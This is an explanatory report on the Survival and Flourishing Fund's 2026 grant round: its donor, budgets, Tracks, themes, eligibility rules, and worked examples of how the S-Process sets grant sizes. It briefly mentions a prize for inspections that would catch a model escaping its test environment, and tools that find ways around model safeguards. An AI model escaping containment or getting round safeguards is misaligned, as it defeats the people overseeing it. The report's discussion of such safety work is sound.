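# The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 grant round

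## The 2026 funding call and the people behind it

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a philanthropic project that collects applications from charities and companies, invites outside evaluators to judge them, and publishes the resulting grants. Its first round was at the end of 2019, the earliest entry in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor who helped build Skype, is the donor for the 2026 round. Much of the money is for work on the danger that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end or permanently cripple human civilisation. SFF estimated that Tallinn would give $20 million to $40 million in 2026, through one large round and three small ones on other causes.

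### Jaan Tallinn and existential risk

Tallinn was a founding engineer of Skype, the internet calling service, and of the file-sharing program Kazaa. According to SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn*, a biography on the website of a Singapore conference on AI, he later co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute. He also sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety and used to be an investor director of the AI company DeepMind.

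His best-known holding today is a stake in Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Dario Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, approached him for money in early 2021, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* ("How Anthropic made one of its first investors a billionaire", 2026). Tallinn later led the company's $124 million Series A, an early funding round. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years*, puts the stake's reported value at about $18 billion. The whole 2026 call would cost between 0.1 and 0.2 percent of that. This comparison is good only for the order of magnitude, because the $18 billion is a second-hand figure from December, months after the call opened, and shares are not cash.

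SFF's call does not identify the assets that pay for the grants. *Jaan Tallinn’s Philanthropic Pledge* (Tallinn, 2020) suggests that cryptocurrency once set the scale of Tallinn's giving. In it, he publicly committed to a programme of donations for 2020 to 2024. His commitment for 2024 was 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. That price was $2,100, so the commitment was $42 million. *Jaan Tallinn’s 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reported $51 million of "endpoint grants", meaning money that reached its final recipients, plus $2 million for administration and philanthropic software. The pledge ended with 2024, so it does not cover the 2026 round. The round's estimated budget is roughly two-fifths to four-fifths of what he gave through all channels in 2024.

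He gives to reduce existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002. A disaster can be existential even if everyone survives it, as with a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would not be existential if civilisation recovered. People who put existential risks first usually argue that humanity can learn from an ordinary catastrophe and do better the next time, but would have no second chance after an existential one.

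Tallinn's list of such risks also includes synthetic biology and "unknown unknowns", which he discussed in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021). But he talks most urgently about AI. In early December 2026 he told the BBC that no government had grasped what could happen in the next few years, and he called for a moratorium on training further models, though people could keep using existing ones. Of training he said "that process needs to stop" (Dina, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*, 2026). According to Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026), he reasons that developers increasingly use AI to create more AI capability, so progress feeds on itself and could eventually continue without human help. Tallinn, who funds work on the dangers of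 AI through this round, also owns a large stake in Anthropic, and he wants the company and its rivals to stop training new models.

Tallinn wrote that when he first took an interest in AI safety, almost everyone who knew anything about it lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, with a few more in Oxford, so he found his collaborators there. The circle is still fairly small. For example, Nathan Labenz, an evaluator in SFF's 2025 round, had interviewed Tallinn on stage for the *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018* and first met him eight years before that.

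### Who pays, who organises and who judges

Tallinn, the Funder, supplies the money and gives the evaluators guidance on his priorities. SFF invites these evaluators, called Recommenders, to judge applications for a single round. It also runs the application process and publishes the results. A separate company, Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), builds the evaluation software.

SFC is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter, and Tallinn is its primary client. In a 2024 advertisement for a software engineer, at $250,000 to $350,000 a year, SFF said the software was meant to help philanthropists delegate deliberation about grants to advisors they trust. Tallinn relies on a dozen or more such advisors for a few months, and a procedure combines their views with his own. He does not employ permanent programme officers to pick the recipients,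 as a conventional foundation would.

In its general guidance to applicants, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls itself "a website" and "not a grantmaking entity" because it does not distribute money. It publishes recommendations, and Tallinn may decline or change any of them. Charities receive their money through a donor-advised fund, an account at a sponsoring charity that makes grants on a donor's advice. Companies may receive either a non-dilutive grant from SFC, for which they give up no shares, or an investment.

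This account describes the cash flow accurately but understates SFF's influence, since SFF decides who may apply and, together with the Funder, draws up the list of possible Recommenders. SFF has also not always kept to the distinction. In 2024 it announced that it "will also be making some grants" through a body called the Initiative Committee. The phrase "an SFF grant" usually means a grant that SFF recommended and Tallinn paid for.

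The sample award letter from Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC) requires a company that takes a grant to indemnify both SFC and Tallinn against claims arising from its business.

Recommenders change from round to round, and SFF names only those who agree to it. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists nine of the twelve people who served in 2025, including Nate Soares, a prominent AI safety researcher, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. For 2026, SFF asked for suggestions for recommenders on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place. It wanted expertise well beyond AI, including in brain-computer interfaces, mRNA treatments and legal work against concentrations of power.

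### The budget

The largest part of the call is the Main Round, which has three Tracks. A Track is a panel of Recommenders with its own emphasis and its own estimated budget. The Main Track is the general one, while the Freedom and Fairness Tracks, which SFF created in 2024, look at how AI might concentrate power or spread it. Alongside the Main Round, SFF added three Theme Rounds, each for a single cause and with Recommenders of its own. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave these estimates when it posted the call on LessWrong:

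| Part of the call | Estimated budget | Recommenders |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $10–20 million | 6 |
| Freedom Track | $2–4 million | 3 |
| Fairness Track | $2–4 million | 3 |
| Main Round, subtotal | $14–28 million | 12 |
| Climate Change | $2–4 million | own panel |
| Animal Welfare | $2–4 million | own panel |
| Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment | $2–4 million | own panel |
| Theme Rounds, subtotal | $6–12 million | |
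| Total | $20–40 million | |

The call offers $20 million to $40 million in total. At either end of that range, half the money goes to the Main Track and 30 percent to the Theme Rounds. Excluding the Theme Rounds leaves $14 million to $28 million, which is a closer estimate of what the call offers for AI safety.

The division between AI and non-AI funding is approximate. SFF does not restrict the Main Track to AI, and it says the outcome of a round depends on who reviews it. Some of the climate, animal and self-enhancement money could also go to AI-related work, because SFF expressed particular interest in climate and animal projects that involve AI, and it justified the self-enhancement theme as a way for humans to keep pace with AI. Still, a charity that restores wetlands or campaigns for farm animals could apply without mentioning AI, and no earlier SFF call had set aside a separate budget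 for either cause.

These figures are all estimates, not caps. SFF expected to distribute $5 million to $15 million in its main 2024 round, but its recommendations totaled $19.86 million.

### The calendar

SFF appears to have opened the call by early March 2026. Its *S-Process Tracks*, last updated on March 4, directs applicants to the 2026 round. SFF usually launches a round six to eight months before making its recommendations, so the Main Round's September date also suggests a launch between January and March.

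| Round | Applications due | Last day to approve a Speculation Grant | Results promised | Payment expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Round | April 22 | May 6 | September 2026 | by the end of 2026 |
| Climate Change | June 10 | June 24 | by the end of November 2026 | by the end of March 2027 |
| Animal Welfare | June 24 | July 8 | by the end of November 2026 | by the end of March 2027 |
| Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment | July 8 | July 22 | by the end of November 2026 | by the end of March 2027 |

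SFF warned that the payment dates could change. It accepts applications all year and moves those that miss a deadline to the next round.

### One application, from form to payment

Charities can apply from almost any country, except those that the United States treats as adversaries. Companies normally need to be in the US, the UK, Canada or Australia. A researcher working alone must first find a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that agrees to receive the money on the researcher's behalf.

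The charity fills in an online form by April 22. It can flag the application for the Freedom or Fairness Track, and it can ask for a Matching Pledge, a promise by the Funder to match other people's donations up to a limit. Submitting the form also requests a Speculation Grant, an early grant that a single trusted person, called a Speculator, can approve. Most organisations have the money within a month of approval, long before the round ends. Approval also guarantees that the application will be considered in the round. Without a Speculation Grant by May 6, the charity would depend on a Recommender adding its application by hand, which SFF says is rare. More than 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a Speculation Grant.

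The application then goes to the Recommenders of all three Tracks, whichever one the charity chose. They must at least skim every application that has a Speculation Grant, but they need not evaluate each one in full. They record in SFC's software how valuable it would be to fund the charity, and they can revise their entries until the end of their final meeting. The S-Process, short for Simulation Process, uses those entries and Tallinn's own valuations to calculate a proposed sum.

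An application to a Theme Round follows the same path, except that the applicant completes a second form and only the Recommenders for that theme read the application. A project can enter only one Theme Round. A Speculator can also redirect a Main Round application to a theme where it seems to have a better chance.

SFF announces the recommendations and contacts the applicants. If Tallinn accepts the recommendation for the charity, the donor-advised fund makes the payment after its own checks, which can add one to three months. By default, the charity must release any intellectual property from the funded work under open licences. There are exceptions for work that publication would undermine, such as designs for tamper-evident parts.

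SFF does not ask recipients for reports and generally does not track how they use the money. Any reporting requirements come from the organization that made the payment. Applicants who receive no recommendation get no feedback.

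## What the money is meant for

Tallinn gives mainly to reduce existential risk, but the Tracks and Theme Rounds of the 2026 call cover much more than that.

### Tallinn's priorities

Tallinn publishes his philanthropic priorities on his website, and SFF gives them to applicants and evaluators as guidance. In a version from the early 2020s, he said his main purpose was to reduce existential risks from advanced technologies such as AI. He justified this choice by three criteria many donors use to compare causes: a problem's importance, its tractability (how much extra effort would help) and how little other people are doing about it.

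He argued that existential risk is important because every other charitable cause takes humanity's continued existence for granted. He thought it was tractable because relatively few institutions produce most scientific and technological progress, whereas a problem like global warming is more diffuse. He had worked on the subject since 2009 and felt this gave him an advantage in spotting useful projects. The field still received disproportionately little money after more than a decade of growth.

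The argument from importance establishes how much is at stake, but leaves open how likely a catastrophe is and how far a grant would lower the odds, so the case for a grant depends heavily on tractability. A handful of companies build the most advanced AI, so the problem involves fewer actors than climate change does, but it is harder to say whether a charity can influence those companies.

The same statement listed causes that Tallinn would probably turn down, including education, healthcare and the arts. He did not think them unimportant, but supporting them would distract him from existential risk.

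The notes to Manifold's interview *Jaan Tallinn: AI Risks, Investments, and AGI* describe the page more narrowly, as Tallinn's top priorities for reducing the risk of extinction from AI. He has also conceded in an online discussion that the page was more than a year old and badly needed an update.

A recent prize gives a better idea of what Tallinn wants to fund now. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, SFC is offering $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between the leading AI laboratories. The laboratories would help inspect one another, under independent supervision, for security problems that arise before a model's release, such as leaks or a model escaping its test environment. Tallinn will contribute at least $5 million, plus up to $5 million more at a rate of one dollar for every two from other funders. The prize is separate from the grant round, but it fits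 his older argument because there are only a few laboratories to inspect.

Recommenders do not have to follow these priorities. SFF says the priorities "play a guiding role" and that evaluators will sometimes support work outside them. It describes its approach as hits-based giving, which means accepting that many grants will achieve little in the hope that a few will achieve a great deal. Letting evaluators follow their own judgement makes sense for a donor who wants unusual bets.

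Still, Tallinn's views matter from the start of the process, not only in the final calculation. Speculators considering an early grant are supposed to balance SFF's mission, Tallinn's priorities and their own reasoning.

Some of the 2026 Main Round results clearly depart from the older statement. SFF recommended $297,000 of Tallinn's money for a healthcare AI project at the University of California, Berkeley, though he had expected not to fund healthcare. It also recommended $408,000 for the Center for Open Science, most of it from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The call had named Tallinn as the only Funder, but the published Main Round grants draw on both men's money, so Moskovitz's priorities now matter too.

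### The Freedom and Fairness Tracks

The Main Track has no list of objectives. SFF hopes the Track's grants will support fairness, freedom and "many other values", and says the Track has a larger budget because of this breadth. The other two Tracks each start from a definition.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls a society free when people can pursue their own goals, alone or in groups, without fear of arbitrary interference from those in power. It calls a society fair when morally arbitrary facts, such as where someone happened to be born, do not avoidably determine that person's chances in life. (The birthplace example is an illustration, not part of SFF's definition.)

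The Freedom Track responds to the danger that AI will concentrate authority in governments, companies or elsewhere. SFF first published its objectives in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Application Announcement* (2024), and kept them for 2026:

- Protect meaningful freedom of speech, taking into account that people have limited attention and may never hear what others are free to say.
- Preserve other individual liberties, including privacy, private property and freedom of association.
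- Maintain the sovereignty of separate, self-governing territories, so that humanity can try different ways of regulating technology. These territories must respect basic human rights and avoid harming other territories.

The Fairness Track asks how AI could "empower the disempowered". Its worry is that a privileged few will take the wealth and power while everyone else bears the risks. It has four objectives, which SFF also carried over from 2024:

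- Empower the global majority, meaning most of the world's people, who live outside the rich Western countries, in relation to the uses, risks and benefits of AI.
- Anticipate, understand and resist monopolistic practices in the development and control of advanced AI.
- Prevent unnecessary conflicts and abuses of power that arise from unfair discrimination.
- Widen representation in AI governance, in access to the technology and in the benefits of AI services.

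Both Tracks are about concentrated power, but some problems fall mainly under one of them. If a government gave every citizen the same excellent AI assistant and read all their conversations, the benefits would be equal, but the citizens would not be free in SFF's sense. A company that respects its customers' privacy and never censors them, but charges a price that only rich countries can pay, mainly creates a problem of fairness.

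SFF regards the two values as compatible, but they can conflict over particular policies. A law that forced a dominant AI company to share its models would widen access and weaken a monopoly, but it would also interfere with private property. SFF does not need its evaluators to agree about such a law, because each Track has its own panel.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says it has separate Tracks because, in today's politics, the left or the right tends to take ownership of a value, and a committee that looks for bipartisan agreement may then neglect that value even if everyone would benefit from it. SFF therefore recruits reviewers who specifically espouse each value. It says that it does not intend either Track as general support for left-wing or right-wing politics, and that lasting change often needs centrist or bipartisan agreement.

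The objective about self-governing territories is in tension with Tallinn's call for a moratorium on training new AI models. A moratorium works only if nearly everyone observes it, while the Freedom Track is meant to help places choose different rules. SFF's condition about harm to other territories could reconcile the two. If training an advanced model anywhere endangers people everywhere, no territory could defend it as a local choice. But someone who thinks the danger is small would read the same condition as letting territories train whatever they like. Pronomos Capital Management is the 2026 recipient that most obviously matches the self-governance objective. SFF recommended $250,000 for its work, including education and advocacy for self-governing jurisdictions.

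SFF also claims that freedom and fairness are an "indispensable stepping-stone" to reducing future risks to humanity, because a society's values affect how it develops AI. The connection is fairly direct for freedom, since a permanent dictatorship would itself be an existential catastrophe. It is looser for fairness. Broader representation might restrain a company that would otherwise risk other people's lives, but broader access to powerful models could also help people who want to misuse them. SFF does not say which effect it expects to be larger.

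### Why add other causes?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) wants the Theme Rounds to reach different types of organisation, including some whose work may not have found support before. Its organisers say that "an ethos of compassion and humanity" is essential to a good future for sentient beings. SFF published drafts of all three theme announcements and asked potential Recommenders and applicants to comment.

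A donor who worries mostly about AI could object to the whole idea. *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* explains the reasoning for a much narrower approach. Its author estimates that engineered biological threats, autonomous weapons, mass unemployment and cyber risk together carry an existential risk in the low tens of percent. The author thinks unaligned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people that does not share their aims, would almost certainly cause an existential catastrophe if alignment theory were still anywhere near its present state. The author therefore concentrates on work that might delay or avert it.

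If those estimates are right, even preventing engineered pandemics is a distant second priority, and it is hard to see how restoring wetlands could compete. But this conclusion depends heavily on the near-certainty of disaster. A donor who thought superintelligence had a one-in-ten chance of ending in disaster would have more reason to spread the money, as would one who believed the best AI safety projects already had enough funding. SFF makes neither argument explicitly, but offers a separate case for each theme.

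### Climate change

SFF notes that industry has had growing and measurable effects on the environment. It calls AI's share of those effects "currently tiny on a global scale" but says it could become much larger over the coming decades, for better or worse. Most of these future effects are hard to measure or even imagine, but carbon emissions are relatively easy to measure and already matter worldwide, so SFF treats them as a natural place to start.

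SFF points out that continued warming could do increasingly serious damage to wildlife and agriculture, and that some damage has almost certainly happened already. AI could help by speeding up the spread of carbon-neutral energy, or make warming worse by using more energy. SFF invites projects that apply AI to the problem, as well as work on alternative energy, carbon capture, farming, ecosystems and policy.

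But a problem can be serious and easy to measure without needing a few million dollars more. Governments, companies and large foundations already spend vastly more than that on climate change. In an older statement, Tallinn himself used global warming as the example of a problem less tractable than existential risk. The connection to AI does not make the argument work, because SFF itself thinks AI's present environmental impact is tiny.

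A better defence would be that the climate field, for all its money, overlooks some good ideas. A small grant could matter a lot to a promising method that had failed to get funding from a government or a big foundation. Recommenders who know the field would be more likely to find such a project than a panel of AI specialists, which is a sensible reason for a separate round. But this defence holds only if the round funds unusual projects, because another small contribution to a popular climate charity would have little effect.

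### Animal welfare

Only one of SFF's two arguments for helping animals involves AI. The other would apply even if AI never advanced any further. SFF's mission concerns all sentient life, and the fund is "highly confident that animals are sentient". People want to be treated with compassion and justice, so SFF concludes that they should extend the same principles to other sentient beings, including animals.

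The argument about AI is more speculative. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the moral ideas that people build into institutions today could affect the norms, laws and training objectives that shape AI systems. How humanity treats animals may therefore influence how AI later treats sentient beings. That would include humans if the gap in power between AI and people became as large as the gap between people and farm animals.

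The weak point is the link between an animal charity's work and an AI model's values. Suppose a campaign persuades a country to ban small cages for hens. For the ban to affect AI, it would have to change what developers want their models to value, and training would have to instil those values reliably. If developers can instil values reliably, they could teach a model to care about animals without waiting for farming to change, and if they can't, the ban won't make the model care about animals either.

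Public attitudes might still decide what developers teach, so the argument has some merit. But it favours work on the values of AI systems, which serves the goal more directly than general animal advocacy. *ai safety landscape and strategic gap*, a review commissioned by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, treats making advanced AI go well for animals as an area of AI safety in its own right. But the round is also open to alternative proteins, legislation, farm technology and research into communication between species.

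The Main Round overlaps with the animal welfare theme. In the 2026 Main Round, SFF recommended $111,000 for Earth Species Project, which uses AI to study animal communication and could easily have belonged in that theme.

### Human self-enhancement

SFF defines self-enhancement broadly enough to include clothing, eyeglasses, antibiotics and paper, all of which let people improve their bodies or minds at will. The Survival and Flourishing Fund wants to support research into new technologies of this kind and philosophical work on how people should use them. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

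1. AI could entirely replace the human species if humanity is careless. Leading AI researchers and company heads have publicly warned of a risk of extinction.
2. The world has an enormous demand for intelligence, because people use it to solve problems such as disease.
3. This demand is very unlikely to fall in the near future.
4. Enhancing human intelligence would offer another way to meet it, and would let people keep pace with AI "both economically and ecologically".

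The argument depends on enhancement arriving in time. Tallinn's warnings about AI concern the next few years. A technique that improved the intelligence of embryos would take nearly two decades to produce an adult, even if it were ready today. Something that worked on adults, such as a brain-computer interface, could help sooner, but it would have to improve as fast as software does, and an enhanced person can't be copied onto thousands of machines the way a model can.

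Enhancement looks more useful if governments slow AI down. A pause of twenty or thirty years would give people time to become better at solving the alignment problem before anyone built superintelligence. That would fit Tallinn's support for a moratorium, though SFF does not present the theme as a companion to one. But cleverer people might also build dangerous AI faster, and if only the rich could afford enhancement, it would create the sort of inequality that the Fairness Track exists to oppose. SFF's interest in philosophical research could include both concerns, but it does not resolve them.

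### Who may apply, and on what terms

A non-profit must already have charity status or a fiscal sponsor that does. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also expects a company to be incorporated and have a company bank account. It usually accepts companies from only four countries. It may make exceptions, but could then ask for stricter commitments to open-source development or other legal restrictions, so that the spending satisfies American charity law. Charities can apply from almost anywhere, so a start-up outside the four countries may find it easier to work with a charity, if its project suits one.

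Past recipients must apply again for each round. A university or large organisation can submit several applications, as long as each comes from a separate laboratory or project with its own plan for impact. Someone who enters two rounds must submit separate projects, each with a different team, plan and budget, and not the same proposal under a new title.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's default rule on open release specifies the CC-BY licence for written work, which lets anyone reuse the material if they credit its creator. For software, it specifies the MIT and Apache 2 licences, which also allow commercial use. A research charity may have planned to publish everything anyway, but a company may have to give competitors the product it hoped to sell.

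The tamper-evident parts that SFF exempts from this rule show whether someone has opened or altered a device. Inspectors might use them to check that nobody has interfered with AI chips, but a published design could help someone forge an intact seal. In the 2026 round, SFF recommended $598,000 for TamperSec, which works on hardware security for verifying AI and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

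The exception could plausibly cover other work, because SFF gives tamper-evidence only as an example. A tool that finds ways around a model's safeguards would raise a similar problem, since attackers could use it too. SFF has no general rule for such cases, so an applicant would do well to settle whether the exception applies before accepting the money.

### Three invented applicants

An American charity might offer legal advice and a secure messaging service to employees who want to report dangers inside AI laboratories. It would apply to the Main Round and probably flag the Freedom Track, because its clients need to speak out against powerful companies. If a Speculator approved an early grant, the Recommenders on the Main, Freedom and Fairness panels would have to at least skim the application. None of the Theme Round panels would see it.

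The charity would need to keep details that could identify a whistleblower out of its application, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) may show the application to its advisors, affiliates and anyone it enlists as an evaluator, and may share it with other Funders. The open-release rule would cover the charity's messaging software, which might be an advantage, since outside experts could check the code for security flaws. Psst.org is a real organisation of roughly this kind, and SFF recommended at least $243,000 for it in 2026.

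A Kenyan charity that uses AI forecasts to warn farmers about drought would have a harder choice. It fits the Climate Change round well, particularly given SFF's interest in combining AI with climate work, but only the climate Recommenders would evaluate it there. It could instead enter the Main Round and flag the Fairness Track, arguing that it brings the benefits of AI to people who might otherwise miss them. All three Main Round panels, but not the climate panel, would then see the application.

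The charity could not enter the same project in both rounds. The climate panel would understand the forecasts better, while the Fairness panel might care more about who receives them. The charity would not fully control the choice, because a Speculator could move its Main Round application to the climate panel.

An independent researcher in London working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, would be ineligible for a grant without a fiscal sponsor. With a sponsor, the application could go to all three Main Round panels. SFF does not help applicants look for alternative funders, so the researcher would have to find a willing charity alone and early enough to meet the April deadline. James Payor's research on the foundations of formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check that software behaves correctly, entered the 2026 round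 through a sponsor. SFF recommended $207,000 for it, with the Good Forever Foundation as the receiving charity.

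## How the S-Process sets the size of each grant

Each Recommender in an SFF round draws a curve for every applicant they evaluate, showing how much good another dollar would do at each level of funding. Recommenders do not vote on grants or name amounts. The Funder draws similar curves for the Recommenders, and software then calculates the grants from both sets of curves.

The S-Process uses curves that cover a wide range of possible budgets, so the software can simulate how an extra million dollars would be allocated. The Funder sees the resulting grants before committing the money.

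### Drawing the curves

Economists call such a curve a marginal utility function. It normally slopes downwards, because a charity spends its first money on what it needs most. The first $100,000 might pay a founder who would otherwise have to quit, while the tenth $100,000 might only add to the charity's reserves. If the curve reaches zero at $1 million, the Recommender thinks any money beyond that would do no good.

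The values have no fixed unit. A Recommender who doubled every number they had entered would still recommend the same grants, because where their next dollar goes depends only on how the applicants' values compare.

In 2021, Recommenders described a curve with three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount at which further dollars became worthless, and how much the curve bent between those points. Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, explains that this rewarded charities for asking for too much. Suppose the first dollar is worth 10 and the curve is a straight line. If the charity can use $100,000, its 90,000th dollar is worth 1. If it convinces the Recommender that it can use $500,000, the same dollar is worth 8.2, although the charity would do the same work with it.

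By 2024, Recommenders could build a curve out of several straight segments, so they could put a high value on a charity's first $100,000 and little or none on the rest. Zvi used this to mark down requests that looked too big for the charity's circumstances. He guessed that asking for more still helped a little on average, but he knew of at least one Recommender with whom it had backfired.

The software does not let a curve rise, which makes some projects awkward to describe. If a laboratory needs a $300,000 machine, the first $200,000 is useless without the last $100,000. A Recommender can only approximate this by giving the whole $300,000 one flat value and hoping that the grant does not stop partway.

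### Discussion and revision

Recommenders read one another's notes, meet to discuss the applicants, and change their curves as they learn more. In 2024 they had three or four meetings of three hours each, mostly with members of their own Track. Recommenders declare conflicts of interest, and the others vote on whether someone with a conflict should stay out of a decision.

They also use approval voting to decide what to discuss, so each person can back as many topics as they like and the most popular topics come first (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

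The Recommenders never have to agree. When they hear that a charity has just lost its director, one can lower the charity's curve while another, who thinks the director was the problem, raises it. The discussion affects grants only through these individual changes, so a charity can still receive a grant after most of the Recommenders have criticised it.

The Tracks make it harder to share information. Zvi was on the Freedom Track in 2024 and could compare notes with only two other people, though he had well over 100 applications to consider. The three of them could not divide the work as efficiently as a panel of twelve could have.

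### Why nobody knows a Recommender's budget

The Funder's curves show how much he values sending the next dollar through each Recommender. Suppose Tallinn has two Recommenders, A and B, and plans to give away 7.5 units of $100,000 each. He values the next unit at 12 − 2*a* if it goes through A, who already has *a* units, and at 9 − 2*b* if it goes through B, who has *b*. He should let A direct 4.5 units and B direct 3, because the next unit would then be worth 3 to him through either.

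Tallinn can change these curves and the total after he has seen the Recommenders' reasoning, so no Recommender can know their own budget until he has finished. Habryka, in the conversation with Chen, called it very valuable that the Funder decides last. A Funder who had expected to give $2 million might find the reasoning in the evaluations poor and give $200,000 or nothing. If he had promised each Recommender a budget at the start, he would have given up control of the money before seeing any of their work.

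*SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), a critical account by a member of the 2026 Main Track, says that even Recommenders have little idea how much each applicant will get, though it accepts that some of this is inevitable in a system designed to keep power with the Funder. It adds that Recommenders who put in more time tend to get larger budgets, which gives them a reason to work well beyond the hours SFF asks for.

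Budgets can end up far from the estimates of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). In 2025, SFF expected the three Freedom Track Recommenders to direct a total of $2 million to $4 million. They directed $13.99 million, an average of $4.7 million each. SFF gave the same estimate for the three Fairness Track Recommenders, who directed a total of $1.8 million. A Freedom Track Recommender with an average budget who had thought carefully about only the first $1 million would have allocated most of the money by guessing.

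### Dividing the money

Now A and B have to divide their money among three charities, X, Y and Z, which already have *x*, *y* and *z* units respectively. A values the next unit for X at 10 − 2*x* and the next unit for Y at 4 − *y*, and sees no value in Z. B values the next unit for Y at 6 − 2*y* and the next unit for Z at 8 − 2*z*, and sees no value in X.

If A and B ignore each other, A gives X $350,000 and Y $100,000. The next unit is then worth 3 to A at either charity, so A cannot gain by moving money between them. B gives Y $100,000 and Z $200,000, and the next unit is then worth 4 to B at either charity.

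Y has received $200,000, half from A and half from B, and neither counted the other's grant. If B does count A's grant, Y already has one unit, so B's first dollar to Y is worth 4 instead of 6. B then gives Y only $50,000 and has $250,000 left for Z.

In SFF's software, the Recommenders take turns allocating money. According to Zvi, each one gives their next $1,000 to the applicant they value most, considering what all the Recommenders have given so far, until every Recommender's budget is gone. Zvi (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, written after his fourth SFF round, reports that the core process has not changed since 2021.

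If A and B take equal turns, the calculation goes like this:

1. A spends the first $300,000 on X, which A still values more than Y. B gives Z $100,000, by which time Y looks equally good to B.
2. B divides the remaining $200,000 equally between Y and Z and runs out of money. Y now has $100,000 and Z has $200,000.
3. A has $150,000 left and gives X another $50,000. X and Y are now equally good in A's view.
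4. A divides the last $100,000 between them, with about $33,000 for X and $67,000 for Y.

B reached Y first, so A saves money there and can spend more on a favourite. The table compares this result with the simpler calculations. It also includes a slightly different rule from *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026), which announced a new funding platform based on the S-Process.

| Rule | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
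| Each ignores the other | $350,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| A goes first, and B counts A's grants | $350,000 | $150,000 | $250,000 |
| Equal turns of $1,000 | $383,000 | $167,000 | $200,000 |
| Lightcone Commons rule | $368,000 | $141,000 | $241,000 |

On Lightcone Commons, people who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one person wants to fund it up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they split the first $100,000 and the second person pays the remaining $50,000. In the example, A has 60 percent of the money, so A pays 60 percent of Y's first $136,000, the most A thinks Y should get, and B pays the rest.

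Habryka also describes SFF's own process as funding projects in proportion to budgets, so its software may not use strictly equal turns. Y's grant differs by about $26,000 between the two rules. Under either rule, Y gets less than it would if A and B had ignored each other, and A and B have more to spend on the charities that only one of them likes.

Tallinn can now see where another $200,000 would go. On his curves, A and B would each direct $100,000 of it. Repeating the calculation with equal turns gives X an extra $47,000, Y an extra $93,000 and Z an extra $60,000. If he thinks Y already has enough, he can keep the money or change how much he defers to each Recommender.

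Tallinn can also adjust individual grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) leaves the Funder free to make grants that the process did not support. In 2023, Tallinn gave $1 million to the Tegmark group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before the round had finished, and the round arrived at a figure of $223,000. Since 2025, the algorithm has favoured applicants who agree to take some of their money as a Matching Pledge.

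### Can a Recommender game the turns?

Taking turns gives people a reason to hide what they want. Suppose B guesses that A will support Y anyway and enters a value of zero for Y. B then gives the whole $300,000 to Z. A sees that Y has no money and gives it $100,000.

B prefers this outcome. By B's honest curves, the dollars that Y and Z receive are worth a total of 20, compared with 19.2 in the honest result. The trick cuts Y's grant from $167,000 to $100,000. If A also hid an interest in Y, Y would get nothing, and both Recommenders would be worse off than if they had told the truth.

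Habryka expects the Funder to look out for this, which is another reason for the Funder to go last. Zvi thinks people can game the system somewhat, but not without being obvious. He says SFF is unusually good at getting everyone to avoid doing so.

A crude version would be easy to spot. If B had praised Y in a meeting and then rated it worthless, somebody would probably ask why. But B could also lower the first-dollar value from 6 to 5, which would look like an honest change of mind. The 2026 round had about 200 applications, so Tallinn could hardly check every small change. The process still depends on choosing Recommenders who don't want to misreport their valuations.

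### The Synthetic Mean Recommender

Since 2024, SFF has added a simulated evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, to the people on the three panels. Its curve for each charity is an average of all the Recommenders' curves. It is separate from the AI Recommender that Habryka says has also been in every round.

In the example, the average of A's and B's curves is 5 − x for X, 5 − 1.5y for Y and 4 − z for Z, counting A's value for Z and B's value for X as zero. If all 7.5 units were allocated using these averages, X would get about $319,000, Y $212,500 and Z about $219,000. The next unit would then be worth about 1.8 at each charity.

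Y gets about $46,000 more than it would under equal turns, because it is the only charity that both people like and their support adds up. X gets about $65,000 less, because averaging halves A's support for it.

This calculation exaggerates the effect on a real round, because the Synthetic Mean Recommender directs only part of the money. It accounted for roughly a tenth of the funding SFF recommended in both 2024 ($1.69 million of $19.01 million) and 2025 ($3.58 million of $34.33 million).

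Averaging also gives more influence to Recommenders who use larger numbers. If A multiplied every value by ten, A's own grants would stay the same, but the average would mostly reflect A's opinions. In the example, X would get $450,000, Y would get $300,000, and B's favourite, Z, would get nothing. The Survival and Flourishing Fund therefore weights the curves so that each Recommender has equal influence. One simple way to do this would be to rescale everyone's curves to the same total before averaging them.

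The average gives Recommenders a reason to evaluate charities that they would never fund themselves. Zvi entered values even for applications he thought very unlikely to reach his own bar, because those values would affect the Synthetic Mean Recommender. He had read most of these applications once and looked at a few of the linked documents. The average therefore includes many quick impressions, which count as much as opinions that took someone several hours to form.

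### Why one enthusiast is enough

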